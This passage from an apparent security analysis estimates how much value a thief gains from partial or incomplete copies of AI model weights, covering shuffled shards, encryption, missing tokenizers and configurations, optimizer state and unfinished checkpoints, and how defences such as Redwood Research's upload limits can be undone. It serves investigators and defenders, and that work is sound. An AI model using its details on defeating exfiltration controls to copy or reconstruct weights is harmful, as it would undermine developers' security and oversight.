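so the model's answers are identical before and after, while most of the weights are in new places. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests making changes of this kind regularly, to frustrate an intruder who copies a model piece by piece. Rearranging the units is very fast, and the same trick works for attention heads and for the numbers in the vector that passes between layers.

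Suppose a thief has seven slices of the Llama model and copies the eighth after the developer has shuffled the units across all the shards. The new slice has 3,584 randomly selected units from each layer, but the thief already has about seven eighths of them, so only about 448 per layer are new. If the developer has also reordered the vector passed between layers, the new slice reads and writes its numbers in the wrong places, and even those 448 are useless as they stand.

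The defence is weaker than this example implies, because an attacker may be able to convert the pieces back to a common form. Brown and colleagues tested a version that changes the attention weights. They could easily undo the changes in one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but recovering all the layers at once was much harder. They concluded that the defence is not enough by itself. Adding noise to the weights made the changes harder to reverse, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and they expected a skilled attacker to filter the noise out.

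The shuffling may still help with detection. Redwood Research points out that an intruder would have to either convert the weights after every change, which is hard to do unnoticed on the developer's machines, or send out much more data. An investigator needs to know when the changes happened as much as how many files were taken. If the intruder copied everything between two changes, the pieces fit and the shuffling gave no protection. If the copying spanned several changes, the thief has significant extra work to do, but nobody has measured how much for a large model.

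### Secrets that are worthless in part

Ordinary weights lose their value gradually as parts go missing, so a thief can profit from having most of a model. El Feghali and colleagues built models with a secret that does not lose its value gradually. Anyone can download all the weights and use the model's public abilities. The secret is a short key that lists pairs of heads and units to swap, and making those swaps unlocks private abilities that the developers trained into the rearranged model.

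Researchers tested partial keys on a 180-million-parameter model that had memorized facts about 400 invented people. About 5% of the model's weights had been moved, and the key put them back in position. With the full key, the model recalled every fact. When the researchers applied random parts of the key, with 100 draws for each size, recall stayed near zero until they had used more than 90% of it. Applying 85% of the key left less than 1% of the model's weights in the wrong position, but a thief with that much was hardly better off than one with 5%.

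The tests used small models and exact recall, which is easier to disrupt than a general skill, so they don't show that the method could protect dangerous abilities in a large model. El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security, and they found that private training leaves traces that help identify which weights the key moves. The method also has to be part of training from the start. Applying a key to a finished model just damages it, as the Qwen3-8B test showed.

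Encryption gives a sharper cut-off and works on any checkpoint. Without the key, an encrypted shard reveals almost nothing except its size, so seven of eight are worth no more than one. A thief who has the key can usually decrypt each shard separately, so seven of eight are worth as much as unencrypted ones. A file can also be encoded so that none of it is readable without nearly all of it, which would prevent a thief with the key but a missing shard from reading anything.

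These protections apply only while the weights are in storage. In most systems the chips need decrypted weights to run the model, and Brown and colleagues assume an intruder who has already reached them. Before concluding that encryption makes a stolen shard worthless, an investigator has to establish whether the intruder copied it from a disk or from the memory of a running machine, and whether they could also have obtained the key.

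## Weights without the tokenizer or the configuration

A thief who has every weight of a model in readable form may still lack two small files, the configuration and the tokenizer. The configuration specifies exactly how to combine the weights, and the tokenizer maps token numbers to pieces of text. If the model has a standard design and a published tokenizer, the missing files don't lower the copy's value much. Replacing them could take far more work if the design is unusual or the tokenizer is unpublished, though nobody appears to have measured how much more.

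### What the weights show

A file of weights normally lists each matrix with its name and dimensions. For the 80-layer Llama model, the list would contain 80 similar groups of matrices, one per layer, and an embedding table with 128,256 rows of 8,192 numbers. A thief could learn the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the vector length from this list without running the model.

| Part of the model | What names and dimensions show | What they usually leave open |
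|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | Vocabulary size, vector length | The text behind each row, any scaling factor |
| Attention | Combined size of the heads | Number and size of heads, constants for word order, limits on scores |
| Feed-forward part | Length of the list, two matrices or three | Activation function |
| Experts | Number and size | How many the router picks for each token, how it sets the gates |
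| Layers | Number and order | Which layers look at the whole text and which only at recent text |

One of Llama's attention matrices turns each vector into 8,192 numbers, which the program divides among the heads. The split could be 64 heads of 128 numbers, 32 of 256 or 128 of 64, and the matrix would have the same dimensions in each case. Head size can also vary within a model. Docs.rs' *rlx-gemma 0.2.11* describes a 12-billion-parameter model in Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family whose heads have 256 numbers in the layers that use only recent text and 512 in the layers that use all of it. A thief who assumed one head size throughout would get some layers wrong.

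Some settings can't be inferred from the dimensions of the weights. The first Gemma models multiply each embedding by the square root of the number of values it contains, which is about 55.4 for an embedding of 3,072 values. Forgather, a software framework that supports Gemma 3, specifies this step, the activation function and the attention type of each layer only in its settings and code.

### When a wrong guess shows

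A thief can check a guess about the settings by running the model on ordinary text and measuring its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. The weights work together only under the settings used in training. If someone left out Gemma's scaling factor, for example, each embedding would be 55 times too small relative to what the layers add to it. The model would lose most of the information about which tokens are in the text, and its perplexity would rise sharply. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 128,256 tokens has a perplexity of 128,256, while a working model of this size typically scores below 10.

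A thief can quickly search for missing settings among standard options. If five settings are unknown and each has four plausible values, testing all 1,024 combinations at a minute each would take about 17 hours. The search fails if the right value isn't among those tested. It also becomes impossible if each layer can vary independently, because two kinds of attention in 80 layers allow $2^{80}$ patterns. But developers tend to use regular patterns, such as Gemma 3's five short-range layers followed by one full-range layer.

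Some wrong guesses about the configuration barely affect text prediction. GELU, a common activation function, has an exact version and an approximate one, and their outputs differ by less than 0.001. Han (2024) explains in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* that Gemma should use the approximate version because it was trained with it. A thief who used the exact version would lose very little and might never notice the mistake.

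Other mistakes show up only on long texts. Treating a short-range layer as a full-range one, or the reverse, doesn't change the results on any passage that fits inside the short range. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, found that a widely used program was rounding positions 8,189, 8,190 and 8,191 to 8,192. The program's 16-bit format can represent every whole number only up to 256, so it worked correctly on very short texts.

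A test on a small model can also mislead someone about a larger one. Gemma 2 caps its attention scores. *2x faster Gemma 2 finetuning + 63% less VRAM* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) reports that removing this cap only somewhat worsened text prediction in the 9-billion-parameter version, but that the 27-billion-parameter version was far more sensitive.

An assistant also needs the right markers around each message, and a wrong marker can produce a plausible but slightly wrong answer. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) describes a test of the first Gemma model with a knock-knock joke. The model produced "Gemma who?" with the correct markers, but "Gemma what?" with a marker that Google's technical report had apparently misprinted.

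All of these checks require a tokenizer. A thief who lacks both the tokenizer and the configuration can't easily feed the model ordinary text, which makes it much harder to tell a wrong setting from a wrong token number.

### From a few days to millions of person-years

People disagree widely about how much work a missing configuration would cause. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers an unreleased leading model about which nothing is public. One respondent expects the weights file to reveal quite a lot. They think trying every activation function wouldn't take long if the model uses the same standard one in every layer, but doubt that brute force alone could recover the whole design.

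Another respondent guesses anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contains. Most of that time would go into reinventing the developer's algorithms. As evidence, the respondent cites the effort needed to get Gemma working properly, even starting from a paper and a faulty implementation.

The Gemma case supports a figure near the low end, or below it. Two brothers, Daniel and Michael, listed eight problems after about two person-weeks of work. Most involved rounding or numerical precision in a model that already ran. Other people also worked on Gemma, so the total effort was larger. The brothers could compare several implementations, including Google's own, which a thief with only the weights couldn't do.

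Gemma 3n, released in 2025, had less documentation at first. SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n* describes an outside developer's project to work out the model's memory-saving design from the version for phones and other small devices. That version's file contains the sequence of operations as well as the weights, so the developer had much of what a configuration and code would provide. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* announced the full release a month after the preview, so the period without full documentation was also short.

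Google's Gemini Nano is a closer parallel to a theft of weights alone. According to Dejan, a marketing agency's blog, the Chrome browser stores the model's weights on users' computers in a 3 GB file, but Google keeps the model's definition secret. However, Chrome also has to include software that can run the model. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, from Google, explains that the company later gave developers direct access to that software.

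New components can cause trouble even when their design is public. *Notes on Google Gemma 4*, by ndurner, describes prominent converted copies of Gemma 4 that produced garbage because the people who converted them had compressed a new component, per-layer embeddings, that needed different treatment. Another developer published a version that worked.

None of these developers had to reconstruct a design without any description of it, so the cases don't show how much work a truly novel design would take. They do suggest that standard designs take days or weeks. The upper end of the second estimate, a million person-years, is implausible even for a novel design. A company with 5,000 employees would need 200 years to do that much work, so no AI developer has spent that much labour inventing its methods. A thief with finished weights can also test many guesses in minutes, whereas the inventors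 had to train models to find out whether an idea worked.

Recovering the missing tokenizer or configuration would have to take a great deal of labour to reduce the copy's worth by much. If the cheapest other way to get the same ability costs $50 million and an engineer costs $400,000 a year, one person-year of work would lower the copy's worth by less than 1%. Ignoring computing costs, it would take 125 person-years to reduce that worth to nothing.

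### What coding agents change

AI coding agents can now do some of this work, but most tests give them help that a thief wouldn't have. *T2J-BENCH* (2026) tests agents on converting programs from one machine-learning framework to another. The agents' instructions treat the original program as the specification and advise running it when it's unclear how the new one should behave. A thief without the developer's code has no working original to run, and has to check the rebuilt program mainly by how well the model predicts text.

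*TensorBench* (2026) tested seven agents in the first half of 2026 on a related engineering problem, work on a software framework for the kind of matrix arithmetic that models use. The agents passed between 22.1% and 64.8% of the tasks, with a two-hour limit per task. Stronger models have come out since then.

Agents also tend to stop before finishing long tasks. *EngineAgent* (2026) tests whether they can get models to run in software for small devices, with up to five hours per attempt. To address the early stopping, the researchers added a simple program that restarted the agents until the result passed its checks or time ran out. The same approach suits the search for a configuration, because a thief can score each attempt automatically.

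AI agents probably cut the work of reconstructing a standard design from weeks to days, but help less with a new component unlike anything in public code. A reasonable guess is that a few undocumented components would take some person-months to work out. Nobody appears to have published a test in which agents had a large model's weights but not its design.

The thief may not need to do any of this. The second LessWrong answer calls the scenario unrealistic, because someone who can steal the weights can probably also steal important parts of the code. Banerjee also expects such a thief to have taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets. A machine that serves the model to users must have software that combines the weights correctly, and it often has the tokenizer too. An archive of training checkpoints may have neither, so the assessor needs to know which of these the intruder reached.

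### Rows without labels

Each row of the embedding table represents one piece of text, but the row doesn't say which piece. The inner layers never use the token numbers, only the vectors. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) states this precisely. Let $\pi$ be any renumbering of the vocabulary, and let $\theta'$ be the original weights $\theta$ with the rows of the embedding table and output matrix moved to match. Then for any text $c$ and continuation $z$,

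$$p_\theta(z \mid c) = p_{\theta'}(\pi(z) \mid \pi(c))$$

The two models make the same predictions under different numbering, and all their other weights are identical. A thief without the tokenizer can therefore run the layers and get token numbers, but can't tell which word or part of a word each number stands for. Developers didn't design the numbering to resist analysis, and both the numbering and the model's predictions contain clues, but no one appears to have published a full recovery of a large model's vocabulary from its weights alone.

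Most thieves could download the tokenizer. Companies charge by the token, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the organizations behind major models have published their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they are charged for. These releases include the vocabulary and the order in which the tokenizer merges shorter pieces into longer ones.

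Some companies keep their tokenizers private. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares 11 tokenizers but leaves out those of Claude and Gemini because Anthropic and Google haven't released them. Both companies offer a service that counts the tokens in a text but doesn't reveal the tokens themselves or the vocabulary. *Qtok* (2024) warns that unofficial copies of closed tokenizers are unreliable.

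A public service can still reveal which tokenizer it uses. Some tokens appear so rarely in training that the model never learns to use them, and it often fails when asked to repeat them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) used such tokens to examine Mistral's closed models. The "medium" model failed on strings that also cause trouble for Llama 2, which was consistent with the evidence from the miqu leak. The "large" model failed on tokens from Mistral's own open models and sometimes produced special markers that later appeared in another Mistral tokenizer.

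Token counts are weaker evidence. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found them useful for comparing services, but two models from the same family can have different tokenizers or count tokens differently. A thief could use counts to rule out a candidate tokenizer more confidently than to confirm one.

The vocabulary matters much more than the exact rule for splitting text. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić, 2024) reports a test of GPT-2 with its usual vocabulary but a different splitting rule. The model's prediction error rose 8%, from 0.930 to 1.005 bits per character.

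### Fitting a different tokenizer

A model can also work with a tokenizer it wasn't trained with, if someone supplies suitable embeddings. Minixhofer and colleagues trained a small network to produce them. The network splits each new token into tokens from the old vocabulary, reads their embeddings, and predicts one embedding for the new token. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Neto, 2025) describes a method that needs no training. It copies the embeddings of tokens that appear in both vocabularies. For each remaining token, it approximates the token's embedding in another model as a mixture of the shared tokens' embeddings, then applies the same mixture in the model being changed.

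The recovery ratios in the table's brackets assume that guessing scores 25% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. "Zeros" means that Goddard and Neto filled the rows of all unshared tokens with zeros.

| Model and new tokenizer | How the new rows were filled | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GPT-2's tokenizer | Predicted | 59.6% → 53.0% (81%) | – |
| The same | Predicted, then 800 million tokens of training | 59.6% → 54.4% (85%) | – |
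| Mistral NeMo 12B, Llama 3's tokenizer | Mixtures | 64.5% → 62.2% (94%) | 55.9% → 14.6% (26%) |
| The same | Zeros | 64.5% → 58.5% (85%) | 55.9% → 3.3% (6%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo's tokenizer | Mixtures | 72.0% → 70.6% (97%) | 82.6% → 78.0% (94%) |
| The same | Zeros | 72.0% → 68.7% (93%) | 82.6% → 77.8% (94%) |

A model gets worse at arithmetic when its replacement tokenizer splits numbers differently from the original. Mistral NeMo and Qwen split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 uses groups of up to three digits and has 1,110 tokens for numbers. Models with mismatched tokenizers often gave single-digit answers to problems that needed longer ones. When both tokenizers used single digits, models kept most of their mathematical ability.

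Some of the remaining loss comes from the training text, not the swap. When Minixhofer and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 800 million tokens with its original tokenizer, its MMLU score also fell, from 59.6% to 57.8%. With a tokenizer made for code, the average score on programming tests fell from 28.1% to 23.2% after the swap and rose to 27.6% with training.

These methods need little compute. Minixhofer and colleagues trained in two stages on about 4.1 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $300 at the chip price assumed earlier. Goddard and Neto's method took 38 to 74 seconds on one chip for a 1-billion-parameter model.

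Later work has improved the methods or applied them more widely. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) trained the prediction network to copy the original model's behaviour, and this raised the score on a yes-or-no reading test from 67.5% to 74.0%. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used Goddard and Neto's method to reduce the vocabulary of three Qwen3 models from 151,000 tokens to 49,000. The models kept much of their performance on harder tests but got worse at tasks that depend closely on text prediction.

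A thief who knows nothing about the old tokenizer can't use either method, because both start from tokens whose embeddings are already known. The results are more relevant to a thief who has identified part of the vocabulary, perhaps from an earlier public model. In the test with rows of zeros, which roughly matches that case, Mistral NeMo had correct embeddings for only 54% of the new vocabulary but kept 85% of its MMLU score above guessing, although the shared tokens probably included most common English words.

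*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a complete loss of the tokenizer. Llama 3.2 3B was given the Qwen2 tokenizer and a new embedding table and output matrix that reused nothing from the old ones. After training to match the original model, it scored close to the original on several tests, including MMLU. But the original could serve as the teacher because it still had its tokenizer, and a thief's copy would not.

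If every other approach fails, the thief can discard both matrices and retrain them, as if a shard containing them were missing. All the layers are intact here, so retraining should take less than the 2% to 30% of original training suggested for a missing end shard.

### What the files disclose if nobody runs the model

A configuration can be worth stealing even without weights, because it describes part of the developer's design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that drew on 20 experts, is the most detailed study of such secrets. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. These insights can be in code, configurations, weights and people's memories, and according to the report, access to weights can reveal some of them.

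The left column below lists example insights from the RAND report. The right column gives a judgement about what a thief could learn from a configuration and the matrix dimensions.

| Insight | What the files disclose |
|---|---|
| Use of experts | Number and size of experts, and how many the model uses per token |
| Low-precision number formats | The storage format, which may differ from the one used in training |
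| Balance between model size and training data | Model size only |
| Methods for cleaning data or generating it | Almost nothing |
| Training on human preferences | Almost nothing |
| A small draft model that speeds up a larger one | Its design, if its files are present |

These files contain no trace of most of the methods used to turn a design into a capable model, which fits Banerjee's view that weights reveal little beyond the architecture. A commenter on Banerjee's essay thought that a file storing the model as a software object may disclose more of the design than one storing a plain list of numbers. The commenter also suggested that the weights might reveal some of the training data.

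A model's name alone can reveal its developer's plans. Dejan's *There’s a small army of on-device models coming to Chrome* lists model names found in the browser, including one that describes a 24-layer "drafter" for a model labelled Gemini XL. The name suggests that Google had built or planned a draft model of the kind in the table. Special markers in a tokenizer can similarly show that a developer trained a model to use tools.

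Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give a thief a capability that is ready to use, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. An insight is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers, although a thief without them could sell it. If a setting in the configuration reduced the computing needed for training by 5%, a rival that spends $1 billion a year on that computing would save $50 million a year until it found the same idea independently.

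The setting may also reveal less than it seems to. A rival who sees that a model uses 8 of 256 experts still doesn't know how the developer kept training stable, or whether that ratio was better than the alternatives. Outsiders can sometimes infer parts of a design from a model's speed and outputs, and the configuration then only confirms what they inferred. A rival learns the most from an unfamiliar component that works, because the matrix names and dimensions show that a successful developer chose it and may show roughly how to build it.

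RAND's report rates the security of insights and weights separately, and allows a company to protect one more strongly than the other. It also warns that old training checkpoints and abandoned code can contain sensitive methods. A rival might therefore learn from an archive of failed experiments which designs the developer tried and rejected, even if the archive contained no model worth running.

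## Weights without optimizer state, and optimizer state without weights

A thief who has a model's weights but not its optimizer state can train the model further with little extra compute. Theft of the optimizer state alone is easier to misjudge, because files labelled "optimizer state" often contain a complete copy of the weights. A developer who trusts the label may record the theft of a whole model as a minor loss.

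### How Adam updates a weight

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out the formulas that the Adam optimizer uses. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of one weight $\theta$ at training step $t$. Adam first updates two running averages, which both start at zero:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are by default 0.9 and 0.999, so $m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and $v$ the last thousand. Because both start at zero, they are too small at first. Adam corrects for this and then changes the weight:

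$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t} \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The first average records the direction of recent gradients, and the second records their size regardless of direction. If the gradient is 0.02 at every step, the fraction is 1 and the weight moves by $\alpha$. If the gradient alternates between 0.02 and −0.02, the first average stays near zero and the weight moves by about a twentieth of $\alpha$.

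Predictions depend only on $\theta$, so companies that release open-weight models usually leave out the optimizer's averages, and people who fine-tune those models usually start with both averages at zero. *MISA* (2025) describes a method that trains a few parts of a model at a time and clears the averages whenever it switches parts. In a test on Llama 3 8B, keeping the averages made no significant difference to the fine-tuning loss. Keeping them made pretraining worse, and the researchers could only guess why.

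### What a fresh start costs

On the first step after a reset, $\hat m$ equals the latest gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so Adam moves every weight by the full $\alpha$. Later in training, when gradients are mostly noise, a typical step is about $0.23\alpha$. The first step is more than four times that size, and the excess takes about 20 steps to fade. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving the optimizer state out of a checkpoint can cause large spikes when training resumes. Trainers usually limit this with a warm-up, starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually.

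Losing the optimizer state did very little lasting harm in the most direct test. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, cleared both averages every 1,000 steps while training a 100-million-parameter model for 20,000 steps. The final loss was 3.161, compared with 3.155 without resets. When the averages were stored in 16 bits, resets lowered the final loss from 3.181 to 3.158, because rounding at that precision left the second average unchanged on about 95% of steps.

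Someone who continues pretraining usually also raises the learning rate. Developers reduce the rate towards the end of a run, often to a tenth of its peak, and a finished model learns new material better if the rate goes up again. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, using models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text, then reset the optimizer and continued with up to 300 billion more. The table shows the largest temporary rise in loss on the Pile.

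| Peak learning rate in the second stage | Second stage on the Pile again | Second stage on a newer dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003, as in the first stage | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.0006 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

A rise of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability, on geometric average, and a rise of 0.35 about 30% less.

Most of this rise came from the higher learning rate. One run on the Pile also began with a fresh optimizer but kept the rate at its low final value, and its loss didn't rise. A developer who raised the rate with the complete optimizer state would probably have seen much the same increase as a thief without it. Models trained at the re-raised rate recovered slowly, even on familiar text.

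Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reset in another experiment. They trained a model on three samples of one dataset in turn, holding the learning rate constant across the boundaries and clearing the optimizer's running averages at each one. The loss jumped sharply each time, but the model recovered immediately.

When 5% of the second stage's text came from the Pile, the models trained in two stages ended with an average loss on the two datasets only 0.02 higher than models trained from scratch on both, at either size. Scores on most tests were also close, although the 10-billion-parameter model trained in two stages got 28.8% on MMLU and the one trained from scratch got 37.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that this was because they had used relatively little training data.

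Lacking the original training text hurts a thief more than lacking the optimizer's averages. The larger model's loss on the Pile ended 0.23 above its starting point when the second stage included no Pile text, and 0.04 above when it included 5%. A thief with the optimizer state but not the data would still face this problem.

There is less evidence on how many tokens a large model needs to recover. Kroonen AI's *The Optimizer State Bug*, a post on a personal blog, describes a run that accidentally lost its optimizer averages. Its loss was 2.68 when training resumed and settled around 2.0 about 50 steps later. Marin, a project that publicly documents its training runs, changed the attention design of a 32-billion-parameter model during training. It kept the optimizer state but warmed up the learning rate again, and according to Marin the model caught up in about 6.5 billion tokens. If a thief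 who restarted the optimizer on a dense 70-billion-parameter model needed that many tokens to recover, the computing would cost about $3,800 at the prices assumed earlier, which is negligible compared with the cost of training such a model.

A copy saved while the learning rate was still high may not need the rate raised again for further training. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) tested a schedule that holds the rate constant between datasets. An image model trained this way did about as well as usual on its first dataset and retained more of that performance after training on a second.

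The developer may be able to make it harder for a thief to resume training with a fresh optimizer by rescaling the weights. Doubling one attention matrix and halving its partner can leave every prediction unchanged, but Adam's steps are then too small for the first and too large for the second. Kim (2026) rescaled a 123.8-million-parameter model this way in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* and resumed training with a fresh optimizer. The loss was almost the same at the restart, but after 5,000 steps the perplexity was 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the original model. Rebalancing the matrices removed nearly all the difference, so rescaling would be a weak defence against a thief who noticed it.

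### Whether Muon changes the answer

Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have used on models with up to a trillion parameters, keeps one running average instead of two. In Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, the update for a weight matrix $W$ with gradients $G_t$ is

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\mathrm{NS}(M_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathrm{NS}$ evens out the matrix so that it has nearly the same strength in every direction. Developers typically still use Adam for the embedding table and some other weights.

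Losing this average should do even less harm than losing Adam's. Because $\mathrm{NS}$ gives every update nearly the same overall size, the first steps after a reset are noisier than usual but not larger. This follows from the formula, though nobody appears to have tested it on a large model.

The thief's choice of optimizer may matter more than the missing state. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with Adam, on mathematics problems. It scored 61.7% on GSM8K when fine-tuned with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Scores on common-sense questions were equal. The researchers also tested two 561-million-parameter models, one pretrained with Adam and one with Muon. Switching to the other optimizer raised final perplexity by about 1% for the Adam model and 3% for the Muon model. These gaps shrank by 78% and 39%, respectively, when the researchers froze the original weights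 and trained only small added matrices.

Optimizer files would show which optimizer the developer used, but the weights may show it too. Qu and colleagues found that matrices trained with Muon spread their strength over noticeably more directions.

Another approach is to fix the length of the weight vectors during training. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that a 150-million-parameter model trained this way resumed smoothly without warm-up. But that run reused its optimizer state, so it doesn't show what a thief without the state would face.

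### When the optimizer files contain the model

*Model Checkpointing*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's DeepSpeed training software, explains that each process saves its part of the master copy of the weights along with its optimizer state. DeepSpeed includes a tool that extracts the 32-bit weights from the optimizer states of a ZeRO checkpoint. According to the documentation, people can then load these weights without DeepSpeed or publish them on a model hub.

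For a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the usual recipe, the optimizer files total 840 GB, of which 280 GB is a master copy of the weights at higher precision than the ordinary 16-bit copy. A thief who took all the optimizer files and none of the files labelled as weights would still have every weight. If the thief took only some of the optimizer files, the master copy would have gaps like those in the flat lists described earlier.

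Optimizer files may not mark where one matrix ends and the next begins. *LLMTailor* describes a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint whose optimizer file combines the values for all the weights into two groups, regardless of layer. This offers little protection, since anyone who knows the model's design also knows how many numbers each matrix contains.

The contents of a checkpoint also depend on the settings. DeepSpeed has options to keep the master copy and the averages in 16 bits. Doing both would shrink the 70-billion-parameter model's optimizer files to about 420 GB, and they would still contain every weight. Another option leaves out weights that training doesn't change, so a checkpoint from fine-tuning a few layers may contain only those layers. Its theft could still be a serious loss if the rest of the model is public.

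When a checkpoint has no optimizer state, DeepSpeed can also create a new master copy from the 16-bit weights, with some loss of precision. A thief with only the 16-bit weights therefore doesn't need special software to continue training.

Many training programs run on the PyTorch framework. Its distributed checkpoint format stores whatever the program gives it, so an investigator has to look at the program that saved the checkpoint. PyTorch's built-in Adam doesn't make a master copy, so a program that relies on it normally keeps its most precise weights with the model, and the optimizer entries contain only the averages and a step counter. A program that makes its own master copy could save it in either place. In the accident with this format that Kroonen AI describes, the weights loaded correctly even though the optimizer state was lost.

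File size doesn't always show whether optimizer files include the model's weights. Files with 8 bytes per weight could hold two 32-bit averages and no weights, or a 32-bit master copy of the weights and two 16-bit averages. The developer can check by opening its own copy of the files and looking for values that match the model's weights when rounded to 16 bits.

### What the averages reveal by themselves

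If the stolen files contain only the optimizer's averages, the thief can't run the model, because weights as different as 0.02 and −0.3 can have identical averages.

The second average does give a rough idea of which weights matter most. If a weight's gradients are usually large, a small change to that weight has a large effect on the model's predictions. A common measure of this is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In its usual approximate form, it adds up a weight's squared gradients $g_n^2$ over $N$ examples. At each training step, Adam instead averages the gradients over a batch and then squares the result:

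$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n^2 \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n\right)^2$$

Gradients with opposite signs cancel in Adam's version but not in $F$. Adam's running average also includes gradients from earlier versions of the weights.

These differences mattered little when Li, Dangel and colleagues substituted Adam's average for $F$ in six settings in *Fishers for Free?* (2025). The settings included merging fine-tuned models, removing 75% of an image model's weights, and deciding which fine-tuned weights to keep. Adam's average did slightly worse than $F$ at choosing which weights to remove, but better in one merging test. It beat the simple alternatives, such as choosing weights at random, in all six settings.

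Most of these uses also require the weights. For example, the score for deciding whether to remove a weight is $\theta^2 F/2$. Someone who has the weights and suitable data can calculate $F$ directly, which took between 2.5 seconds and about 14 hours in these tests. The averages therefore add little to a theft that already includes the weights.

The averages can be informative without the weights in one of the six settings, which compares training datasets. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on 22 datasets and used the averages to predict, for each dataset, which of the others would be most useful to train on first. These predictions were better than ranking the datasets by size. A rival might similarly use stolen averages to guess what kind of data a developer fine-tuned on, but it would need averages from the same base model trained on known datasets for comparison.

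A thief might also learn something about the latest training text from the averages. If a model has separate embedding and output matrices, an embedding row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the input. A very small second average for that row would then suggest that the token had been rare in recent batches. Nobody appears to have measured how much a thief could learn this way.

There is fairly good evidence that Adam's average of squared gradients identifies important weights in small models, but this is untested on anything close to a leading model. The largest language model in the study, T5-Large, has fewer than a billion parameters. Developers of large models also often set $\beta_2$ to 0.95, which makes the average cover only about 20 steps. In one test of learning several tasks in turn, that setting lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.8%. Merging also worked less well when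 the models had not finished training, so averages from an early checkpoint may identify important weights less well.

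## Copies taken before training was finished

Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so a thief who copies every file in one may not have the finished model. The worth of such a copy depends on when the developer saved the checkpoint.

| When the developer saved the copy | What it can do | What the thief still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | Write fluent text with serious mistakes | Nearly everything |
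| Late in pretraining, before the learning rate falls | Recall most of what the finished model knows, but do worse at mathematics and code | A short final phase, then post-training |
| At the end of pretraining (a finished base model) | Continue text well and solve many problems when shown examples | Post-training |
| Partway through post-training | Work as an assistant | Usually more reinforcement learning |

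A copy taken early in training is worth little, but any later copy can be worth most of what the finished model is worth, unless the developer spends about as much on reinforcement learning as on everything before it. At least one company has reportedly done so.

### What the second half of pretraining adds

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the prediction losses of more than 400 language models:

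$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is smaller for larger models. Only the third term changes during a run, and it shrinks ever more slowly. For a model with 70 billion weights and a planned run of 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

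| Share of the run | Third term | Loss | Probability given to the correct token, compared with the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.305 | 2.078 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.160 | 1.934 | 93% |
| 50% | 0.102 | 1.875 | 98.2% |
| 90% | 0.087 | 1.860 | 99.7% |
| 100% | 0.084 | 1.857 | 100% |

The second half of the run costs as much as the first but improves the model's predictions by less than 2%. A thief with a half-trained copy might therefore skip the rest and go straight to the final phase. Developers sometimes cut pretraining short themselves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nonprofit Ai2 stopped pretraining its open 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion tokens, although the schedule ran to 5.93 trillion.

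The formula somewhat overestimates the quality of unfinished copies, because DeepMind fitted it to runs in which the learning rate had fallen by the end, and a copy saved while the rate is still high performs worse. DeepMind's models were also smaller than this one and trained on far less text. A small difference in loss can also mean a large difference in scores on a hard test.

### Scores along public training runs

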